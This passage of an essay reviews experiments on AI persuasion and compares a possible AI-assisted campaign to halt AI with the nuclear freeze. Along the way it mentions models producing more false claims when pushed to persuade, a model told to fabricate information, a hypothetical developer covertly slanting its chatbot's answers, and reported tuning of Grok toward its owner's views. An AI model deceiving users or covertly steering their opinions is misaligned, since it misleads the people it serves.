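In the first experiment, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Over six exchanges, that comes to nearly 1,800 words from the AI and a little over 300 from the debater.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the lead. In the second experiment, they held some of the AI's replies to an average of about 51 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds. The lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The same models did 4.2 points better when their length was not restricted. Participants found the restricted AI more human, but thought its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

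The researchers think the AI wins largely because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted, and across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the persuasive effect. This evidence is good but indirect. The restriction changed length and speed together, which also reduced the number of claims, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

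The number of checkable claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. The reported increase after coaching implies that debaters went from about three checkable claims per conversation to fewer than five, yet the restricted AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better. The best debaters may have been more persuasive with each claim.

When given the same room to write, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best-prepared debaters in the world. It pulled ahead by doing more of what they did, and there is no sign that it had found an unfamiliar way to control people.

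### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. An earlier version of the paper gave the figures as 17.2p and 6.4p and called the AI nearly three times as effective, a wording that some commentary still uses.

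In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the researchers overstate this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. This objection is fair. The firm's past work for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, who gave about £36.50 each of their own money, while participants in the experiment divided a small sum that the researchers had just given them. The experiment does show that the AI could affect what people did as well as what they said, but it is weak evidence that AI could persuade a voter to change parties over AI policy or a minister to risk a career on it.

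### Accuracy and persistence

An AI that wins by making more claims will also spread more errors if the claims are unreliable. The researchers had software extract each persuader's claims and check them against web searches. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An honest campaign would have to choose its model for accuracy as well as persuasiveness. It would also have to check what the model told people, though with dozens of claims in every conversation, humans could check only a sample.

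Outsiders cannot easily repeat this check on the experiments themselves, because the researchers have published only 24 example transcripts and the measures they computed from the rest. The AI Security Institute does not allow them to release the other transcripts, partly because people could use transcripts labelled with their results to train more persuasive systems.

The most discouraging result for a campaign comes from the follow-up survey in September 2026, when only about 15 per cent of the average 12.9-point effect remained. The survey took place a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The effect of human persuaders also faded substantially, so the fading is not specific to AI. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much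 they gave.

The researchers did not preregister this survey, so its results deserve a little less confidence than the main ones. Linch cites a 2024 experiment with a more lasting effect, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent and the reduction was still there two months later. A false belief about a past event may be easier to change permanently than a preference on pensions or immigration, which people keep hearing about from others. Repeated conversations might also preserve or strengthen the effect, but nobody has tested that in these experiments. A halt that had to last for decades would depend on the effect lasting, unless governments acted while public support was still high.

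### What level of ability this shows

These experiments show that AI can out-persuade human experts in typed, one-to-one conversation, but some descriptions of them suggest more. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the research, previewed the results at Cambridge in a talk titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion? The Science of Superhuman Persuasion* (2026). Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, used the word "Superpersuasion" in his headline and called the results definitive, though he also noted that people could match the AI under artificial restrictions. Readers could take "superhuman" or "superpersuasion" to mean that people cannot resist being persuaded.

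Linch rates present AI much lower, somewhere between an average person and an average professional. The rating covers a broader set of abilities, including winning attention, building relationships, shaping what whole groups believe and deceiving people. Linch accepts that AI beats experts in narrow experiments but gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world so far. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few groups may have tried hard and successful persuasion can be difficult to notice from outside. Linch also thinks that experiments may not bring out the models' full abilities, and that published research lags behind the newest models.

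Both assessments are useful for a halt campaign. The experiments show how well an AI might handle a single conversation, but the campaign would also have to decide whom to approach, keep a coalition together and respond to events over several years. For those tasks, Linch's lower rating seems the safer assumption.

The AI's persuasion was far from near-irresistible, since more than half of the opponents were not won over. Adding more information, the method that beat the debaters, is unlikely to close the gap by itself. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, came with a gain of about 4 points. The researchers found that the effect tracks the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further tripling should add about the same again. At that rate, doubling the AI's effect of 12.9 points would take about 1,000 claims in one conversation, more than anyone would read. This is only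 a rough extrapolation, and a future system might persuade in some other way.

### From paid participants to a political campaign

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, points out that the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from people whom researchers pay to talk with a chatbot. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. His point matters even more if the AI's lead depends on writing more text. Someone earning £12 an hour will read six 300-word replies about the state pension age, but someone who receives the same text from a stranger on their phone may stop after the first line. A campaign might then have to write shorter messages, and at human length the AI was no more persuasive than a well-coached debater.

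Legislators differ from the participants in several ways that probably favour human persuaders. They tend to know more about policy, and the AI's lead over humans was smaller among participants who already knew more about their proposal (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. A legislator may trust a long-serving adviser, who can also make their case face to face, where an AI could not deliver 300 words in an instant. The experiments may also have held human persuaders back. To keep AI-written text out of the chats, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A lobbyist can send a briefing prepared months earlier, possibly written with AI.

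A participant also lost nothing by moving a rating from 40 to 55. A legislator who supports a halt could lose donors or a ministerial post, and information about the dangers of AI does not prevent those losses.

The results for hostile audiences are more encouraging for a campaign. The AI beat humans by 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to a proposal and by 3.7 among those who began relatively favourable, although the second group had less room to move. But even the opponents had agreed to a civil conversation, and most had no personal stake in winning it, so they are a poor guide to how an engineer would respond to an argument for abolishing his own job.

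Participants also had no particular reason to distrust their partner. In *Language models are persuasive*, which discusses two experiments from 2025, the psychologist Tom Stafford says that people in such research give the AI at least the benefit of the doubt, and that it would lose its power to persuade if they stopped trusting it. An honest campaign would tell people that they were talking with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so disclosure may make little difference on ordinary topics. It could matter more when the topic is AI itself, since listeners might wonder whose interests the system serves.

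None of the ten proposals concerned AI. Many people have thought less about a halt than about immigration or the monarchy, which could make their views easier to change. But the case for a halt rests heavily on predictions about systems that do not exist yet. An AI can supply plenty of facts about current models, but a web search cannot settle the central claim, that more capable ones would probably kill everyone. If the AI's advantage comes mostly from checkable facts, it may be smaller on this subject than it was on pensions.

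Participants also heard only one side, so the experiments don't show how much of the 12.9 points would remain if an equally capable AI argued the other. Stafford expects that anyone an AI persuades in one direction will meet persuasion in the other, and that whatever led them to their original view will influence them again. How well the effect holds up against opposing arguments matters more for a national campaign than the AI's lead over debaters, because AI companies would have good reason to reply.

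Those companies could also gain power by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that this may happen when both sides of a dispute can use the best AI. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small groups, such as grassroots activists, compete with richer opponents. A group campaigning for a halt might benefit in this way, but only while the companies it wanted to stop, or the makers of freely available models, let it use a system good enough to compete.

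## What makes AI persuasive, and what a national campaign could expect

The AI systems that beat elite debaters in 2026 used a strategy that researchers had identified in a larger set of experiments the year before. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and varied the models and their instructions to learn what made them persuasive. Their results give some idea of how much more persuasive AI could become, and how much accuracy a campaign would lose in the process. But the outcome of a national campaign depends mostly on how many people talk with the AI and how long its effect lasts, and both have been low when measured.

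### What made the models more persuasive

The experiments were much like those of 2026, with a control group and ratings before and after a text conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Across all the models, larger ones were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Among the models that companies had refined themselves, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points. Since the two versions are probably the same size, the difference must come mainly from post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has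 learned from a large body of text. In a direct comparison, the gap between the two versions was 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computation.

The researchers also trained some models specifically to persuade. Their best method raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models. Campaigners for a halt and their opponents could therefore both get a capable system without depending entirely on the leading companies.

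Tailoring the AI's arguments to each voter, which worries many people, made little difference. Giving a model the participant's initial views, and in some versions their age, gender and party, added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1. Instructions mattered more. Models simply told to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The simple instruction also worked better than two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long, non-judgemental conversation about personal experience).

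The number of checkable claims explains much of this pattern. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions tested, and for 75 per cent among the models that companies had refined.

This may also explain why other studies found smaller effects. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which a chatbot was only about as persuasive as a campaign video. The chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI in the 2026 contest wrote in a single reply, and its instructions stressed listening and rapport. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that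 interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British experiments, by contrast, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Conversation seems to make an AI more persuasive mainly when the AI uses it to supply more information.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 466,769 of the models' claims using software that they had checked against professional fact-checkers. The software rated 81 per cent of the claims more accurate than not. But whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5 dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.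 The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate than the older one, by about 13 percentage points.

The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per person, compared with about one in the average condition.

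The false claims do not seem to make the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Models probably make false claims because they run out of good facts when pushed to produce many. If so, an honest campaign could keep most of the persuasive effect by giving its AI enough true claims.

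Some American firms already restrict their systems in a similar way. Convos runs AI text conversations for political campaigns, and its founder, Tom Carroll, told CBS News that its AI discusses only material the campaign has loaded into it (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The restriction should reduce errors, though it also limits how many claims the AI can make.

A campaign could not rely on its audience to catch the AI's mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Opponents would be more attentive, and could publish any false statement the AI had made. A campaign warning about the dangers of AI would look particularly foolish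 if its own AI misinformed voters.

### Experiments on voters

The British experiments concerned policies, many of which participants had probably thought little about. Changing people's choice of national leader is a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

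In the United States, where 2,306 people took part, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that these effects were roughly four times those of television advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effect in Canada was nearly three times the American one, but fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from referring to facts. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that by the end, about one voter in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, had moved from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting them.

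Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertising from earlier elections, which makes the comparison with advertising less impressive. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot and a video in the same experiment and found no advantage for the chatbot. Still, it is notable that supporters of each candidate in the American experiment moved towards the one they opposed, late in a bitter campaign.

Opinion on a halt may be as easy to move as opinion on pensions was in the British experiments, because most people's views on it are not yet tied to a party. If the parties took opposite sides, the question could become more like an American presidential race, where AI moved opinion less than a third as much. A campaign would therefore get its best results early, before its opponents had made the question partisan.

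Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but their views still shifted, according to Nature Asia (2025). Chen and colleagues tested disclosure by having their chatbot tell some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human. This made no difference to its persuasive effect, either immediately or five weeks later. A campaign chatbot that disclosed it was an AI would therefore lose little persuasiveness within a conversation, although fewer people might agree to start one.

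Lin and colleagues also found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them all to be truthful. The same model could therefore be more accurate on one side of the debate about AI than on the other, so a campaign would have to test it on the side it planned to argue.

### How long the effects last

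A five-minute chat with a chatbot can still affect people's attitudes a week later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 American Democrats talked with a chatbot about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. Those who discussed Republicans still felt slightly warmer towards them after a week, by about 0.15 standard deviations. The effect was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

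Several studies have measured how much of the persuasive effect remains after about a month. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36 and 42 per cent remained. Lin and colleagues found about a third remaining after more than a month. Chen and colleagues found that support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that states offer their residents rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later it was still up by about 5 points, while 57 per cent of the rise in a broader index of attitudes remained. The effect of the video in their experiment lasted as well as that of the chatbot.

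The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 contest, where 1.9 of the AI's original 12.9 points remained, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI persuasion therefore lasts at least as well as human persuasion, but most of the effect fades in both cases. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which used AI conversations to soften partisan hostility, most of the effects had also disappeared by the later survey.

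These studies covered different subjects and populations, so their results do not form a single curve, but they suggest that about half of the effect, perhaps more, disappears within five weeks and most of the rest within a year. A short, intense campaign just before a vote would lose the least of its effect.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

No experiment has found a point beyond which AI stops becoming more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found only that gains from larger models come slowly, though they mention influential theories of communication that put hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, adding another 12.9 points would take over a hundred million times as much computation as the companies used in 2025, which nobody expects to have soon. Better post-training could raise the effect much faster,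 but there is no comparable trend for predicting those gains.

A comparison of the 2025 and 2026 results suggests that persuasiveness has grown more slowly than AI's other abilities. The models in the 2026 contest were considerably more capable overall than those of early 2025, and the researchers gave them the strategy that had worked best. Yet their effect was 12.9 points in the conversations that the researchers later followed up, and 13.9 on average across the first two experiments, both below the 15.9 estimated for the best combination of 2025 methods. The issues and questions differed between the two years, so this is weak evidence of a ceiling.

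The scale also limits the average effect, because people who already agree have little room to move. If a proposal was already popular, an AI that completely convinced every opponent would still show only a modest average effect. For a halt, the effects on opponents matter more, and they are larger.

None of this rules out near-irresistible persuasion by a future system. Such a system would probably have to rely on more than a single conversation, and experiments using ten-minute conversations with strangers provide little evidence about how well that would work.

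### An estimate for a country

A simple product gives the size of the effect that a campaign could expect:

Average shift in the population = share reached × share of those who complete a conversation × effect on those who complete it × persistence

Suppose a campaign reaches half of a country's adults and a fifth of them complete a conversation. The AI moves these people by 12.9 points, as it did in the 2026 contest, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts. The average shift across all adults is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 12.9 × 0.4, or about 0.5 points. If the campaign reached 90 per cent of adults and 80 per cent of them completed a conversation, the shift would be about 3.7 points.

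The assumption that 40 per cent of the effect persists is realistic for one month. For five to ten months, the measured effect of 1.9 points replaces 40 per cent of 12.9 points, and the two estimates fall to about 0.2 and 1.4 points. Given the uncertainty in the follow-up, the second estimate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

The assumed response rates are much too high. Chen and colleagues paid for advertisements on Meta that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two statements to it. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that before the 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting the liberal candidate hired Convos to text more than a million voters, which led to more than 10,000 conversations (about 1 per cent) in under three weeks.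 Vector Political, another firm that runs AI text conversations, told CBS News that over three million messages had led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent of messages.

The firms reported these figures themselves, and some voters probably received several messages, so the rate per person could be higher. But three quite different efforts all had rates near 1 per cent. Most of the conversations were probably also shorter than those in the experiments. A partner at Vector Political told KERA News, in *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. On these figures, between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the people contacted exchange that many.

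| Case | Adults reached | Of those, complete a conversation | Shift at once (points) | After about a month | After five to ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest assumptions | 50% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ambitious assumptions | 90% | 80% | 9.3 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Measured response rate | 50% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At the measured response rate, the lasting shift is about 0.025 percentage points, too small for an opinion poll to detect. In a country of 50 million adults, the campaign would contact 25 million people and have 250,000 conversations. If support for a halt among those 250,000 people was still about 5 percentage points higher five weeks later, as support for the tuition policy was, the campaign would gain 12,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues reach a similar result for the United States, estimating that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce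 about 57,000 votes.

Even these figures may be too high, because a conversation may work less well on an ordinary voter than on a paid survey participant. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real online advertising. The median answer was 14 per cent. If chatbots' effects shrank by a similar amount, every figure in the table would fall to about a seventh of its value.

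More money would help only up to a point. Chen and colleagues estimate that each vote gained by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for video advertising. But the cheapest method recruits people from Prolific, which has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking with all of them would gain around 5,500 votes.

The low response rate also weakens the case for using conversations instead of written messages. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, so a message would have a larger total effect if it reached more than about one and a half times as many readers as the number of people who would have talked with the AI. Ben Tappin, who co-led the 2025 British experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has concentrated too much on how convincing a message is and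 too little on how many people see it.

Campaigners use the technology despite these numbers, and at least one of them dislikes it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, told CBS News he is "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local consent. His campaign uses AI chatbots to text voters because the chatbots can talk with many more people than his staff could.

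### Repeated contact and a developer's own chatbot

Because the effect fades, a campaign would want to talk with people more than once. Suppose someone has a conversation every month, each conversation adds the full 12.9 points, and 60 per cent of the accumulated shift fades before the next. After several months, their agreement just before each new conversation would settle at about 8.6 points above its starting level. That is more than four times the 1.9 points that remain after a single conversation.

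That calculation is generous, because people would probably gain less from hearing the same case a fifth time, and some would stop answering. Repetition can also backfire, although Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate with repeated exposure. An experiment at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Among people who distrusted scientific authority, repetition made the messages more tiring to read and reduced support for action, while those who trusted scientists became more supportive. A halt campaign that relied on warnings from AI researchers could easily divide the public in the same way.

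A developer that used its own chatbot would have much less trouble recruiting people, because they already use it. If a chatbot with a billion users worldwide, including half of the adults in some country, had a full conversation about a halt with every user, the average shift in that country would be about 6.5 points immediately and 1 point after five to ten months. With monthly conversations, the shift would stay above 4 points, on the same generous assumptions as before. That is several hundred times the lasting effect of a text message campaign.

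Few users would put up with this if the chatbot did it openly. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet does not want to discuss a treaty, and could switch to a competitor. The developer could instead slant the chatbot's answers only when users raised the subject themselves, but then it would reach far fewer people. Slanting answers without telling users would be covert influence on a huge scale, and any company willing to do that to bring about a halt could also do it for its own commercial interests. Myers and Rosenbluth report that the company behind Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, has explicitly tried to make it reflect Musk's views.

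The plan also requires an AI company to campaign for a law against its own business. A company that feared human extinction might do so, particularly if the law bound its rivals too. But investors, staff and governments would have strong reasons to stop it.

### Counter-persuasion

All of these estimates assume that nobody argues back. AI companies already spend heavily on politics, and the British experiments suggest they would be good at arguing back, since post-training is their speciality. If both sides reached the same people with equally persuasive systems, most of the effect would cancel out.

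The American election experiment gives a rough illustration. The pro-Harris AI moved Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. If the electorate had been split equally between the two groups, and each AI had spoken to all of the other side's supporters, the average preference would have moved only 0.8 points towards Harris. Each participant heard from only one AI, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a person who hears both. The second conversation might undo the first, or the person might give up on the subject.

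Opponents might be able to weaken a campaign's AI without one of their own, by warning people about AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 people, some of whom received a short warning before they talked with a chatbot. In the first, which measured donations as well as attitudes, a general warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points. Across both experiments, people who received no warning moved by about 8.4 points, though that figure is very uncertain. A warning removes only part of the effect, but it costs almost nothing and can reach everyone, including people who would never talk with a campaign's AI.

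Opponents of a halt also have less to do. A halt requires new laws in several countries, so opponents succeed if they keep the public divided in one important country.

### Decision-makers and people who already agree

Response rates matter less when the audience is small. Talking with each of the 650 members of the British House of Commons once a month for a year would take 7,800 conversations, fewer than Convos held in Wisconsin in under three weeks.

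The average shift means little for legislators, however, because the campaign needs enough members to move from opposing a bill to supporting it, and to still support it on the day of the vote. If the effect mostly disappears within months, the campaign would have to keep renewing it until then, and opposing lobbyists can do the same. Response rates could also be a problem, since staff read most of a politician's messages, and a member who discovered that a persistent correspondent was an AI might refuse to answer again.

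A campaign could also look for people who already favour a halt and ask them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the British experiments, found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, including real actions such as signing petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues note in their account of that work that the dense factual style that changes attitudes best is less effective at getting people to act. A campaign therefore could not simply use the same AI to change attitudes and to prompt action.

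Aiming at supporters also means the estimate should count new activists rather than the average shift in opinion. Representatives would not notice a shift of a hundredth of a point across 50 million people, but they would notice a few thousand of those people writing to them every month. The AI would help recruit these activists, who would have to do most of the persuading themselves.

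## Earlier campaigns to halt a technology: nuclear weapons and gain-of-function research

Activists have tried before to stop a dangerous technology by persuading the public. In the early 1980s, the American nuclear freeze campaign won most of the votes held on its proposal, but the United States kept building nuclear weapons. Critics of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, never had a mass movement. Yet in 2026 the US government banned federal funding for the riskiest experiments. Neither campaign used AI, but both had to turn persuasion into an enforced halt, as a campaign using AI would.

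### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals at the same time. Both countries could keep the weapons they already had. The version on Oregon's ballot, quoted in *Oregon awaits the freeze* (Matassa, 1982), called on them to "immediately halt the testing, production, and further deployment of all nuclear weapons". The halt would also cover missiles and other delivery systems, and each side had to be able to check that the other was complying.

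Nuclear arms control was popular from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982), more than a million people had endorsed the movement in local and state referendums by March 1982. A Gallup poll had also found that over three quarters of Americans favoured halving nuclear arsenals if the Soviet Union did the same. This was a bigger change than a freeze, which was also conditional on Soviet participation.

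In November 1982, the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in nine states and the District of Columbia. Ranney (1983), who reviewed that year's referendums, found that it won in all of them except Arizona. Nukewatch, a campaign group, counts some 18 million votes on the freeze that autumn, about 60 per cent of them in favour. In Oregon, where 61.5 per cent voted for it, it was the only statewide measure to pass that day.

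These votes had very little legal effect. Oregon's measure, for example, required the governor to write to President Reagan. There is also little sign that the freeze brought extra people to the polls. Ranney found that turnout averaged 37.6 per cent on the freeze, compared with 40.2 per cent on all referendums that year, although some observers had predicted unusual interest.

Members of Congress introduced freeze resolutions in both houses in March 1982. On 5 August, the House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute that instead supported negotiated reductions to equal and much lower force levels, as Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* shows. If one member had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the substitute would have failed.

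The autumn elections helped the campaign. In a CBS poll, 55 per cent of new House members favoured the freeze, compared with 49 per cent of incumbents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*. On 4 May 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

By the time the House voted, the freeze resolution had been weakened. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarises it as a request that American and Soviet negotiators, who were already holding arms talks, pursue an immediate freeze and decide when and how to achieve one. The freeze would not cover submarines. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described the resolution as non-binding and largely symbolic. Just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters had added a clause ending any freeze that did not lead to reductions within a set time. Some of the 278 members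 who voted for the resolution may therefore have wanted a freeze much less than their votes suggest.

Reagan still rejected the freeze resolution, calling the final version "greatly improved" but saying he could not responsibly support it, according to The Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983). The campaign would have needed two thirds of both houses to overcome a veto, and it was seven votes short of that in the House. The resolution failed in the Republican-controlled Senate, and the freeze never became national policy.

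### Why majority support was not enough

Voters gave up nothing by supporting the freeze, because it would begin only if the Soviet Union agreed, and politicians gave up little. According to one historical account, politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections and then weakened the resolution. A member of Congress could vote for the 1983 text and tell constituents that he had supported a freeze, knowing that no weapons programme would stop.

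In March 1983 Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from incoming missiles. The plan took some of the campaign's momentum, since people who feared nuclear war could now support a new weapons programme out of that fear.

The movement was still enormous. In October 1983, a leading pollster called it the most significant citizens' movement of the last century, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*. But media attention fell quickly after that year. In 1984, voters re-elected Reagan in 49 of the 50 states, against an opponent who supported a freeze. Many people must have favoured the freeze but voted for the man who was blocking it, because other things mattered more to them. In 1987, the campaign merged with an allied group.

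A more persuasive campaign would probably not have solved this problem. Under the ambitious assumptions used earlier for a national AI campaign, average agreement would be 1.4 points higher after five to ten months. The freeze already had about 60 per cent of the vote, and another point or two would not have won over the Senate or the president. The campaign needed more voters who would punish a politician for opposing the freeze, and agreement with a proposal is a poor measure of that. Persuading legislators directly might have achieved more, since changing one legislator's vote would have defeated the substitute in August 1982, but the resolution would still have faced the same Senate and president.

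### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, six months after the House vote, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, centred on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, with 62 per cent of the households watching television at that hour tuned to the film. More than two in five Americans saw it. By comparison, about 1 per cent of the people contacted in recent AI text campaigns held a conversation.

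*The Day After* did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war or start a new antinuclear movement, according to *Before and after the day after*, although many people had expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans nationwide on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The one surprising change was a rally-round-the-flag effect, which helped Reagan.

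Surveys taken the same evening cannot detect a change that takes months, but a large delayed effect seems unlikely because persuasive effects tend to fade, as they did in the AI experiments. The film may have failed to persuade because most viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Its vivid picture of the danger gave them little help in deciding whether a freeze or a stronger defence was more likely to prevent a war.

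President Reagan saw the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast, over his chief of staff's objections, according to Craig (2023), in *The Day After*. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". *After the Day After*, a page by the antiwar group World BEYOND War, claims he also wrote that it changed his mind about nuclear policy. But in the diary passage that Mental Floss quotes, Reagan concluded that the country must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure that a nuclear war never happens, which was at least as much a reason to keep his existing policy as to change it.

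Craig argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Even on this account, the film was one influence among several. According to Physics World, the Soviets had suspected two weeks before the broadcast that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack, and at about the same time the United States began deploying Pershing II nuclear missiles in West Germany. If Reagan learned how close the Soviets had come to expecting war, he would have had good reason to reduce tensions even without the film.

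Supporters of the freeze give the movement more of the credit. *Framing Matters* (2012), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says that people credit the movement with creating the conditions for Reagan to stop refusing to negotiate with the Soviets. This overstates how much he changed, because American and Soviet negotiators were already discussing strategic weapons when the House voted on the freeze in May 1983. The treaty that abolished the Pershing II and other missiles of similar range came only in December 1987, more than two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Public pressure probably made negotiating more attractive to Reagan, but Gorbachev's arrival better explains the treaty's timing. There is little evidence that the film changed American policy.

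None of these developments was a freeze. The 1987 treaty removed some missiles, but both countries kept producing others. Reagan's diary entry gives some support to the worry that a leader frightened of advanced AI would want his own country to have it first.

### Gain-of-function research and Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2022 Yudkowsky told Critch and others who hoped to regulate AI to first try getting gain-of-function research banned, which "should be vastly simpler". Wentworth agreed. He wrote that the world had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations but still no ban, even though everyone knows what a plague looks like and no huge industry depends on the experiments.

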